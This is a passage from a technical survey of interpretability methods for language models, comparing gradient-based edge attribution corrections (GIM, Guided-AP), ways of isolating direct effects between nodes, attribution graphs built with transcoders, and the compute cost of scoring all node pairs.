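Some attention scores have near-zero gradients for a reason other than saturation. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a head that puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. If we suppress the first position's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. The same happens if we suppress only the second. If we suppress both, the weight moves to the third position and the output drops to 0.

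The gradient with respect to the attention score of position j is

sⱼ × Σ over the other positions k of sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is a position's weight and g is the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. Two positions with equal values have equal gradients, so their difference is zero, and the only other position has almost no weight. Raising one score helps one position exactly as much as it hurts its twin.

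Suppose the three attention scores are 8, 8 and 0. Lowering one of the first two to −2 reduces the output by 0.0002. Lowering both to −2 reduces it by 0.79, but the gradient estimates for the two changes add up to only 0.0017.

For a source that affects only one of the two positions, the small gradient is roughly correct, because patching that source changes very little. The single patch does not capture the joint effect of the two. But an edge in the usual graph covers all token positions, so corrupting one source can change both keys together. The measured effect of that edge is then large, and the ordinary score does not capture it.

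Edin and colleagues found this kind of redistribution in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), makes three changes to the backward pass:

1. It recomputes the softmax with all attention scores divided by 2, which spreads the weights more evenly, and uses those weights for the gradient.
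2. It treats the normalisation factor in layer normalisation as a constant.
3. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, namely queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two branches of a gated MLP.

In the example with scores of 8, 8 and 0, the spread-out softmax raises the weight on the third position from 0.0002 to 0.009. With the new weights, the gradient formula predicts a drop of about 0.09 when both scores fall. This is still far below 0.79, but it is large enough to keep the edge from the bottom of a ranking. Edin and colleagues chose the divisor of 2 by trying values on Gemma-2-2B with two datasets. They call the approach a naive solution because it assumes that a change always reaches all of the interacting attention scores.

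The halving rule makes a similar assumption, that the activation drops to zero. Suppose the query is 4x and the key is 5x, so their product is 20x². At x = 3 the product is 180. If x drops to zero, the gradient predicts a fall of 360, and halving that gives the correct answer. But if x drops only to 2, the product falls by 100, while the ordinary gradient predicts 120 and the halved one 60. Corrupted prompts rarely set an activation to zero, so the ordinary gradient may often be closer. If an edge enters only the query, the key doesn't change and the ordinary gradient of the product is exact.

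Halving still mattered a lot in practice. Edin and colleagues removed each of GIM's changes in turn, used the resulting method to rank input tokens, and measured how much the model's output changed when they replaced the top-ranked tokens. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the frozen normalisation and 0.09 without the halving. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on a fact-checking task, removing the softmax change improved the result. They ran this test only on tokens, so we don't know how much the softmax change contributes to edge scores.

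### The two approaches on the same edges

GIM needs no adapting, since it is edge attribution patching with a modified backward pass and takes about the same compute. Edin et al. and Zhang and Wang both tested their edge scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of models and tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods. One of the benchmark's measures averages faithfulness over circuits of all sizes, from almost no edges to all of them. This measure ranks edges by signed score, so edges that hurt the right answer are added last, and the average can exceed 1.

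The GIM results and the last column come from Edin and colleagues, and the rest from Zhang and Wang. Most of the two papers' scores for the same methods differ by less than 5%, so it is reasonable to compare them. The largest difference is in the ordinary score on the science questions, which is 1.43 in one paper and 1.08 in the other.

| Model and task | Ordinary score | EAP-IG | Five HVP steps | GIM | Patching each edge |
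|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 | – |

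GIM matched or beat the multi-step correction in every case, with a small fraction of the compute. It also beat EAP-IG with one backward pass instead of several.

In tests on single heads, by contrast, Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly less accurate than ordinary scores in 12 of 13 comparisons. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its error was 55%, against 18% for the ordinary score. This is compatible with the circuit results because GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several attention scores change together, and building a circuit removes many edges together. In the last column, exact measurements of each edge produced worse circuits than EAP-IG did for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so a more accurate estimate of single effects doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

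GIM's advantage also depends on the measure. The average gives every circuit size equal weight, so circuits with fewer than a tenth of the edges, which are the ones people usually want to study, make up only a tenth of it. The benchmark's second measure ranks edges by absolute score and measures how far faithfulness is from 1. On it, GIM and EAP-IG both averaged 0.07, and the ordinary score averaged 0.08. Edin and colleagues think GIM may mainly be better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which the second measure ignores. They also object that this measure penalises methods for correctly finding harmful edges.

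### Learning the error from a few exact patches

All of these methods try to predict the error from the model's mathematics, whereas Guided-AP, by Zhang and colleagues, measures it on a small sample. Guided-AP relies on the errors of ordinary scores following a pattern, so that patching some components exactly also gives information about the errors of the rest.

On a single prompt, many errors have the same sign. The method spends 256 exact patches on each MLP layer:

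1. Sort the neurons by the size of their scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 neurons, drawn equally from the groups, and record the error of each score.
3. Add the median of these errors to the score of every neuron that remains unpatched.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest scores, and replace those scores with the measured effects.

The median matters because a few errors are huge. If seven sampled errors are −0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.15. Correcting by the mean would make most of the other scores worse. The sample also has to be representative. Taking the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead increased the overall error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B.

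The natural alternative is to skip the sample and use the same time to patch more of the top-scoring neurons. Guided-AP reduced the average error relative to this alternative by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. In a comparison on Gemma-2-9B, it was also more accurate and much faster than HVPs or integrated gradients applied to 256 neurons.

This version does little to help find circuits, though. It adds the same number to every unpatched score, which leaves their signed order unchanged, and both Guided-AP and the plain alternative already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

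The version that learns across prompts is more relevant because it gives each component its own correction. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements across 50 prompts, computed the average error in each measured head's score, and added it to that head's average score on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the average scores by 75% in one model and 79% in the other, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the average measured effects without the scores gave errors 6 to 15 times larger.

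The correction did not clearly improve results on subject–verb agreement, and it increased the error by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues measured each head mostly on prompts where its score was large, and its errors there may differ from its errors elsewhere. Where the correction helped, it had to be used on about 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved as much computation as the measurements required. For analyses with fewer prompts, patching the top-scoring heads was better.

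Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP only on heads and neurons. The across-prompt version would suit edge attribution patching well, because that method also averages each edge's score over prompts before ranking. But GPT-2 small has so many edges that ten measurements for each would take about 325,000 forward passes. Measuring only the 2,000 top-scoring edges would take 20,000 passes, but would miss the edges that score near zero because of a flat gradient. Edges that share a target also share a gradient, so their errors may be similar enough for a few measurements per target to correct them all, but nobody seems to have tried this.

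## Direct influence between nodes several layers apart

Every score so far estimates how an edge affects the metric. To work out how a model reaches its answer, researchers often also need to know how much one node influences another. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, they might ask how much head 7.3 changes the query of head 9.6, regardless of how that query then affects the logits.

For heads and MLPs, computing the direct part of this influence requires no gradient. Corrupting the edge changes the target's input by z′ − z, no matter how many layers separate the two nodes. If the target is a single neuron with input weights w, its input changes by w · (z′ − z), ignoring layer normalisation.

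Other choices of node make the question harder. If the nodes are sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream, the stream at every layer consists of nodes, so any effect of layer 1 on layer 9 passes through the nodes in between. If two features are at different token positions, information can travel between them only through attention heads. In both cases, the derivative of the target with respect to the source, which standard software computes in one backward pass, measures the total effect rather than the direct one.

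### Over two million routes

Each attention or MLP sublayer takes the stream x and adds f(x) to it. A small change in the stream therefore gets multiplied by I + J. The identity matrix I passes the change on as it is, and J is the Jacobian of f, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. With k sublayers between source and target, the derivative of the target's input with respect to the source's output is

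(I + J_k) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

Multiplying this out gives 2^k terms, one for each route, because a route can go through or around each sublayer. Only the term I is the direct effect. If no sublayers lie between the two nodes, I is the only term, so the ordinary gradient gives the direct effect.

Between the first and last MLPs of GPT-2 small there are 10 MLPs and 11 attention sublayers, so the gradient sums over 2²¹ = 2,097,152 routes. If each head counts as its own node, every attention sublayer has 13 options (one of the 12 heads, or none), and the number of routes rises to about 1.8 × 10¹⁵.

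The mediated routes can outweigh the direct one even if each sublayer has only a small effect. If every sublayer adds back a tenth of any change it receives, the derivative across 21 sublayers is 1.1²¹ ≈ 7.4, while the direct effect is 1. If every sublayer instead cancels a tenth, the derivative is 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11.

### Subtracting the mediated part

One solution is to compute the total influence and subtract what passes through other nodes. Marks and colleagues did this for their graph of Pythia-70M, whose nodes are features and error terms of each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream.

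Some of their edges go from the stream into a layer's attention or MLP, or from there to the next layer's stream. Nothing lies between the two ends of such an edge, so its score is a plain product of gradients:

score(u → d) = g · (∂d/∂u) · (u′ − u)

Here g is the gradient of the metric at the target d, and u′ − u is the source's change from clean to corrupted.

The remaining edges go from the stream at one layer to the stream at the next. The source can also reach the target through the attention and MLP nodes in between, so Marks and colleagues subtract a product of Jacobians for each of these mediators m:

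score(u → d) = g · [∂d/∂u − Σ (∂d/∂m)(∂m/∂u)] · (u′ − u)

This is correct for Pythia, whose layers are unusual in running attention and the MLP in parallel. Both read the same stream, and neither receives the other's output. Every mediated route between two successive streams therefore goes through exactly one mediator, and the sum removes each route once.

In GPT-2 and Llama, the MLP also receives the output of the attention sublayer before it, so the two mediators are in series. Let A be the source, B and C the mediators, and D the target, and let every direct derivative equal 1.

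| From → to | Direct derivative | Total derivative |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1 | 1 |
| A → C | 1 | 2 |
| A → D | 1 | 4 |
| B → C | 1 | 1 |
| B → D | 1 | 2 |
| C → D | 1 | 1 |

The total from A to D is 4 because there are four routes: the direct one, one through B, one through C, and one through B and then C. If we use ordinary gradients for every derivative in the formula, the product for B is 1 × 2 = 2 and the product for C is 2 × 1 = 2. Subtracting both from 4 leaves 0, but the true direct effect is 1. The formula subtracts the route through both B and C twice because both products include it.

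The error grows quickly with distance. For k mediators in series, the same calculation gives 2^(k−1) × (2 − k) instead of 1. The result is −4 for three mediators and about −20 million for the 21 sublayers between the first and last MLPs of GPT-2 small.

To count every route once, we can sort the mediated routes by the last mediator they visit. From that mediator to the target, a route must be direct. Before it, the route may have gone anywhere. This gives the recursion

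direct(u → d) = total(u → d) − Σ direct(m → d) × total(u → m)

in which we start with the mediators closest to the target and work backwards. In the example, C's direct effect on D is 1. B's is 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, and A's is 4 − (1 × 1) − (1 × 2) = 1.

The same relation also works in the other direction. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, use it to find the features behind a fact that they want to edit in a language model. They put all direct effects into a matrix W and sum over routes of every length:

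T = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

Solving for W gives W = I − (I + T)⁻¹, which recovers all the direct effects from the totals. Liu and colleagues state the formula for matrices with norm below 1. This condition is unnecessary when effects only run forwards through the layers, because no route can be longer than the number of nodes, so the series is finite.

The formula for T is right only if W contains only direct effects. Liu and colleagues compute the entries of W from the Jacobian between two layers' streams. Unless that Jacobian leaves out the MLPs in between, the entries already include mediated effects, and the series counts them again. For example, putting the totals from the table into the series gives 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 for A and D, when the correct total is 4.

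### Gradients around a sparse autoencoder

A language model doesn't contain sparse autoencoder features, so its software has no gradients for them. To get these gradients, Marks and colleagues replace each activation x in the forward pass with

x̂ + ε

where x̂ is the reconstruction from the features and ε = x − x̂ is the error term. The sum still equals x, but the features are now part of the computation.

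Without a further change, every feature has a gradient of zero, because raising a feature raises x̂ and lowers ε by the same amount. Suppose x is a single number, 5, which one feature reconstructs as 4.2, leaving an error of 0.8. If the metric rises by 2 for each unit of x, the feature's gradient is 2 through x̂ and −2 through ε, which sum to 0. Marks and colleagues therefore apply a stop-gradient to ε, which treats it as constant during the backward pass and gives the feature its correct gradient of 2.

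This fix causes an error in the gradients of earlier nodes. With ε constant, a change in x can affect the metric only through the feature, so the gradient at x is 0.84 × 2 = 1.68 instead of 2. Marks and colleagues correct this with a pass-through gradient, which copies the gradient from just after the autoencoder to just before it. Earlier nodes then receive the same gradient as in the original model.

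The subtraction must also include the error terms, because a sum over features alone would leave part of the mediated effect in the edge. In the example, the feature carries 84% of a change in x and the error term carries the other 16%.

Error terms are expensive targets because they are whole vectors, with 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M. Computing ∂d/∂u for such a target takes one backward pass per coordinate. But the score only needs the product of this matrix with g, and if we hold g constant,

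g · (∂d/∂u) = ∂(g · d)/∂u

The right-hand side is the gradient of a single number. One pass computes g and a second computes the product, so the score takes 2 backward passes instead of 513. Each target still needs its own pass, so the total grows with the number of targets.

No edge in this graph spans more than one layer. If an MLP in layer 1 computes a feature that layer 5 uses, the graph represents the connection as a chain of stream features. One can multiply the weights along the chain, but the graph does not distinguish a feature that stays in the stream from one that each layer recomputes.

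Besides the accuracy check on single nodes, Marks and colleagues tested their circuits by replacing all nodes outside the circuit with average values. This test kept the connections between the remaining nodes intact, whatever weights the method had given them. Neither test shows whether the edge weights are right.

### Blocking the gradient at other nodes

A simpler method is to keep the mediated routes out of the gradient. If we apply a stop-gradient to B and C in the example above, the derivative of D with respect to A is 1. This takes one backward pass and works for any number of mediators in any arrangement.

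Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use this method on nodes of a new kind. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of simple matrices, which they call subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures its input along one direction and produces an output along another. Its activation is the first of these measurements. The weight from a source subcomponent s to a target t is

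weight(s → t) = (∂a_t/∂a_s)\* × a_s × g_s

where a is a subcomponent's activation and the star means that gradients stop at all subcomponents except the source. The last factor, g_s, is the source's "causal importance", a number that a separately trained network predicts. It is 0 if one can remove the subcomponent on this prompt without changing the model's output.

The product of the derivative and a_s estimates the effect of removing the source, so the method needs no corrupted prompt. Because of the factor g_s, a subcomponent's weight is zero if its effect on another subcomponent makes no difference to the output, even if that effect is strong. The weights therefore reflect effects on the output as well as influence between nodes.

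To compare connections across a dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues add up the weights over prompts and positions, then divide by the source's summed causal importance and by the typical size of the target's activation. They also compute a version based on the target's absolute activation, because positive and negative weights can cancel across prompts.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that a direct effect can skip many layers, but their appendix defines the weights for "adjacent layers in the computational graph". These descriptions are consistent if two matrices count as adjacent whenever the output of one enters the other through the residual stream.

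How much a gradient can miss depends on the operations between the two subcomponents. Query, key, value and MLP input matrices take their input from the residual stream, so only normalisation separates them from earlier subcomponents. The MLP output matrix comes after the neurons' activation function, and the attention output matrix after the softmax, so edge weights into these two matrices include the slope of a nonlinear function. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that if the softmax is saturated, the edge weights will systematically understate the effect of removing the source.

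Treating queries and keys as nodes lets the graph show how attention patterns arise. In one example, the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v" and assigns ">" a probability of 0.547. Two query subcomponents in the third attention layer received large positive weights from earlier subcomponents, including outputs of the second attention layer. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the two layers work partly in series, and that information from the second helps the third look for an opening bracket.

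Removing the earlier layer's attention output at the last position lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. This shows that the layer affects the answer, but it could also do so through other routes. One could test the weight by removing one source subcomponent, holding the other nodes fixed and measuring the query's activation.

Their other ablations also measured the output. On "The princess lost", removing the subcomponent with the largest direct weight to "her" changed the top prediction to "his". In the bracket example, removing one of the two subcomponents with the largest weights to ">" lowered its probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. These results support the weights from subcomponents to the output, which are the easiest to test, but provide little evidence about the weights between subcomponents.

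### Making the path linear

Stopping gradients isolates the direct route, but the derivative along that route may still poorly predict the effect of large changes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) avoids this problem by rewriting the model so that the path between two nodes is linear. The paper introduced attribution graphs, which show how features, input tokens and output logits affect one another on a single prompt.

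The first step is to replace the MLPs. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network, so its features still affect features after the next MLP through that MLP's nonlinear neurons. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an input vector, which determines how active it is, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The transcoder's only nonlinearity is the threshold at which each feature becomes active.

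The second step is to freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. A head then just adds up vectors from other positions with fixed weights. The weight of an edge is

weight(s → t) = a_s × (output vector of s)ᵀ J (input vector of t)

where J is a Jacobian with gradients stopped at the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalisation factors.

Suppose the source has an activation of 3 and an output vector of (1, 0), and the target has an input vector of (2, 1). If both are at the same position and no head connects them, the edge weight is 3 × (1 × 2 + 0 × 1) = 6. If the source is at an earlier position, its output has to travel through an attention head. If that head gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.5 and turns (1, 0) into (0.4, 0.2), the edge weight is 3 × 0.5 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.5.

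A direct effect in this graph can therefore pass through any number of attention heads, but not through another feature. Between the first and last MLPs of GPT-2 small, blocking the 10 MLPs in between would leave 2¹¹ = 2,048 routes through or around the attention sublayers. It is correct to sum the effects along these routes because heads aren't nodes in this graph. Edge attribution patching, which does treat heads as nodes, would count most of the same routes as mediated. Whether an effect is direct depends on which parts of the model are chosen as nodes.

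Because everything between features is linear, the weights of all edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, apart from a constant for the biases. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) derived the same decomposition in *DifFRACT* for a transformer that generates images from text. Text and image positions share attention layers in that model, so some edges run from text features to image features. *DifFRACT* decomposes a feature's input rather than its activation, which also makes it possible to study what keeps an inactive feature below its threshold.

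An exact sum does not show that the transcoders are accurate. Ameisen and colleagues add each transcoder error back as an error node with a fixed value, so the sum would be exact even if a transcoder had no active features. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so influence cannot be traced back past them. When they analysed a request for malware that used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

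Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for producing attribution graphs for open models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and output logit.

### Features that skip layers

With one transcoder per layer, a graph often contains long chains of near-identical features. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, one path for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" had seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A single missing feature would break such a chain and make it impossible to trace the effect back to its origin.

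They think this happens because the residual stream grows with depth in many models. Normalisation divides by the size of the stream, so the model has to keep amplifying old information for later layers to use it.

Cross-layer transcoders absorb these repetitions. A feature still takes its input from the stream at one layer, but it has a separate output vector for the MLP of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for the MLP in layer ℓ is

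ŷ_ℓ = Σ W(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′, summed over ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

where a_ℓ′ contains the activations of the features in layer ℓ′ and W(ℓ′→ℓ) contains their output vectors for layer ℓ. An edge from a feature in layer 2 to one in layer 6 adds up the contributions of four output vectors, for layers 2 to 5.

On the prompt about capitals, cross-layer transcoders shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 edges to 2.3, and the Copenhagen features merged into features of the first layer. The graphs were also more complete. On a prompt ending in "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues calculated that 61% of the input's influence on the output ran through features rather than error nodes, compared with 37% when they used one transcoder per layer.

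The drawback is that a direct edge in the cross-layer graph may correspond to a chain of steps in the model. In the Copenhagen example, the graph with one transcoder per layer showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't contain this process. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the process also takes place in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism. So for nodes several layers apart, the length of an edge depends partly on how the transcoder was trained.

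The replacement is also far from perfect. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. When its predictions replaced all the MLP outputs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues had excluded those where the model was more than 80% confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. Training a transcoder also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 GPU-hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

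### What frozen attention leaves out

With attention weights frozen, an attribution graph can show what information a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally" because a head attends to a word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but none that link "Sally" to "Aunt", so it leaves out the interesting part of the computation.

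Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers B. The main path in the graph starts from a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" and leaves out how the model determined that 1945 was correct. With further interventions, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that are active on correct answers and crucial to the result, but they could only guess how these features affect attention. They describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases.

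Freezing attention would hide much of the known circuit for the indirect-object task, because four heads in that circuit act by changing the queries of later heads.

Attention scores are hard to include because each is a product of a query and a key. A feature at the current position and another at an earlier position raise or lower the score together, so each weight belongs to a pair of features. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of features. Several heads may also jointly produce a single attention pattern, so analysing each head separately could mislead.

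The graphs also omit features that are inactive on the prompt, even if their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for well-known people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so they don't appear in the graph. To find them, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Edge attribution patching compares two prompts by default, so a node that is active only on the corrupted prompt still has a nonzero z′ − z.

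### How well the weights predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues explain that a direct edge in an attribution graph is nearly certain to pass an intervention test. Their experiments freeze attention weights and hold the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers fixed, so a change in a source feature's activation reaches the target along the same linear path that defines the edge. The target's input must then change by close to the predicted amount, and the agreement is guaranteed when the range ends at the target's layer. The informative results come after this first step, when the target affects other features.

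Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested influence along all routes. They took the absolute values of the edge weights, scaled them so that the weights into each node summed to 1, and applied the same series as Liu and colleagues. On 20 prompts, they then removed each feature in the graph and measured how much the activation of every later feature changed. The rank correlation between influence and measured change was 0.72.

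This is the most direct numerical test of node-to-node influence in any of these graphs, and the result is fairly good, but it doesn't validate single edges. Influence combines many routes, and because it uses absolute values, routes of opposite sign add up instead of cancelling. In the earlier example where A changed C by −2 directly and by +1 through B, the unscaled influence would be 3, while the true change has a size of 1. The experiment also fixed the MLP outputs in the source's layer and the next two, which guarantees some of the agreement for targets close to the source. Since attention was frozen throughout, the correlation doesn't measure what the graph misses by freezing it.

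The case studies test more specific claims, usually by manipulating groups of similar features. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, its graph contains one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the later features for "6 + 9" and for a sum ending in 5, but left the features for a sum of about 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. This confirms that the features for a number ending in 6 influence the later last-digit features and have little effect on those for the sum's rough size.

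Such experiments are easier to pass than a test of the weights would be. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation, because setting them to zero hardly changed the output. They suspect the experiments capture only part of each mechanism, even where the graph is right about a feature's role. Mazur and colleagues judged their interventions by the final image, so those results don't test the weights between features either.

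In a last experiment, Ameisen and colleagues tested how the accuracy of the predictions changes with distance. They made the same small change to the 18-layer model and to its linear replacement, again with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in the stream. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (0.6 to 0.8 in their detailed results), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The squared error was about 0.4 of the squared size of the true change. A cosine of 0.8 alone would cause an error of at least 0.36, so at this distance the replacement gets the size of the change about right and errs mainly in its direction.

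Over more layers, the agreement in direction gradually declines and the sizes can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause, since normalisation would otherwise limit the size of a change. Single-layer transcoders had similar errors in direction, and their errors in size grew slightly faster after several layers. The influence of one feature on another many layers later, through everything in between, is therefore the least reliable quantity one can calculate from these graphs.

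## The cost of scoring all pairs of nodes

Scoring every pair of nodes requires backward passes for the gradients, dot products between each gradient and each source's change, and memory for the results. *Beyond Patching* notes that edge attribution patching needs three passes through the model regardless of the number of edges. The dot products and memory do grow with the number of edges, but this hardly matters when the nodes are heads and whole MLPs. The 32,491 edge scores for GPT-2 small take about 25 million multiplications per token, a fifth of what a forward pass takes. When the nodes are neurons or features, the dot products and memory can require more resources than the passes.

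### One pass for the output, one pass per target

A backward pass computes the derivative of a single number with respect to everything that came before it. Edge attribution patching needs the derivatives of only one number, the metric, so one pass covers all targets. If we instead want to know how much one node influences another, each target is a separate number and needs its own pass.

Gradients lose most of their advantage over patching when we score the total effects for all pairs of nodes. We can measure one source's total effect on every later node by corrupting the source, running the model once and recording the later activations. Patching therefore takes one forward pass per source. Estimating the effects with gradients takes one backward pass per target, which uses about twice as much compute as a forward pass and gives a less accurate answer.

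Gradients still save a lot of computation when there are many sources and few targets. Finding what influences ten chosen neurons late in GPT-2 small takes ten backward passes, whereas patching every earlier neuron would take tens of thousands of forward passes.

The direct effect of one neuron on another at the same position can be computed from their weights and activations, without a backward pass. Total effects require backward passes, which are also the usual way to compute effects that travel through attention heads.

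### Counting pairs of neurons

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. At one token position, the number of pairs in adjacent layers is

11 × 3,072² ≈ 104 million

and the number over all pairs of layers is

66 × 3,072² ≈ 623 million

A model with L layers has L − 1 adjacent pairs of layers and L(L − 1)/2 pairs in total, so including non-adjacent pairs multiplies the count by L/2, which is 6 for a 12-layer model. The table compares neurons with sparse features, assuming 100 features are active in each layer and each score takes 4 bytes.

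| Nodes at one position | Pairs in adjacent layers | Pairs in all layers | Targets | Memory for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 neurons per layer | 104 million | 623 million | 33,792 | 2.5 GB |
| 100 active features per layer | 110,000 | 660,000 | 1,100 | 2.6 MB |

There are about 31 times fewer features than neurons, so there are 31 times fewer targets and 944 times fewer pairs. Sparsity therefore reduces dot products and memory use much more than backward passes.

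Scoring only pairs of neurons in adjacent layers doesn't reduce the number of backward passes, since every neuron after the first layer is still a target. It also discards five-sixths of the pairs, including every connection that skips a layer. This restriction makes sense in a graph like that of Marks and colleagues, where residual-stream features carry information from each layer to the next.

These counts cover only pairs at the same position. If a source can also influence targets at later positions, a 15-token prompt has 120 pairs of positions instead of 15, which gives 75 billion pairs of neurons or 79 million pairs of features. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla would have about 3.5 quadrillion pairs of neurons on a 1,024-token prompt, even counting only pairs at the same position.

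### Edge scores as a product of two factors

In an appendix to the AtP\* paper, Kramár and colleagues worked out how much computation edge scores require. The ordinary edge score is the dot product of the source's change and the target's gradient. The computation needed for the changes and gradients grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and only the dot products grow with the square of the number of nodes.

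For N nodes spread evenly over L layers, a prompt of T tokens and a stream of D numbers, the dot products take

D × T × (1 − 1/L) × N² / 2

multiplications. The factor (1 − 1/L) removes pairs within a single layer. For the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small, this comes to 478 billion multiplications per token, nearly 4,000 times as many as a forward pass uses. Kramár and colleagues note that in Pythia-2.8B the dot products already cost more than computing the factors, even when each MLP is a single node.

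We can avoid most of this arithmetic for edges between neurons. The dot product of one neuron's output weights with another's input weights is the same for every token and prompt, so we can compute it once and store it. Each edge score then takes about one multiplication per token instead of 768, if we hold the normalisation factors fixed. The saving is smaller for edges between neurons and attention heads, because a head's query, key, value or output is a vector (of 64 numbers in GPT-2 small).

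The stored products take up a lot of memory. By the appendix's formula, they are

(L − 1) × (neurons per layer) / (4D)

times as large as the model's MLP weights. In GPT-2 small the factor is 11, and in any model whose MLPs are four times as wide as the stream it is L − 1. A list of all the scores would be just as long. Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find only the largest scores, or those above a threshold, without storing the rest.

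### What the corrections add

A recomputed attention weight depends on the source and the target together, and there are two ways to compute the corrected score:

- Take the dot product of the source's change with a separate vector for each token the head can attend to. This replaces one dot product with (T + 1)/2 of them on average.
- First convert the source's change into the head's own query or key space, then compare it with the clean keys or queries there. The conversion is expensive, but each comparison afterwards involves only 64 numbers.

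In GPT-2 small, the second way becomes cheaper at about 140 tokens.

The MLP correction takes extra computation only if a whole MLP is one node. In that case, scoring an edge into an MLP in GPT-2 small takes 3,072 times as much computation if the source is another MLP and 256 times as much if the source is a head. On short prompts, these edges account for most of the total computation. The next table gives the number of multiplications for edges between layers, relative to the ordinary score. I calculated these figures by applying the appendix's formulas to GPT-2 small, with heads and whole MLPs as nodes.

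| Score | 15 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| With query and key correction | 5.5 | 70 |
| With MLP correction as well | 18 | 82 |

Even the largest of these figures is about 16 forward passes, while patching every edge takes 32,491. For this model, saving compute is therefore a weak reason to leave out the corrections.

GradDrop, the correction for effects that cancel, gives each target several gradients instead of one. Dropping a layer before the target doesn't change the target's gradient, so each target has an average of (L + 1)/2 distinct gradients, or 6.5 in GPT-2 small. The number of dot products rises by the same factor. Single-neuron targets don't need the extra dot products, because their gradients are single numbers, which we can combine before multiplying by anything from the source.

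Kramár and colleagues concluded that the best trade-off between correctness and compute isn't obvious, and they didn't test the accuracy of any of these edge scores.

### Edges between token positions

The usual edge score sums contributions from all token positions, which can distort the ranking. An edge with large effects of opposite sign at two positions can score near zero, and an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

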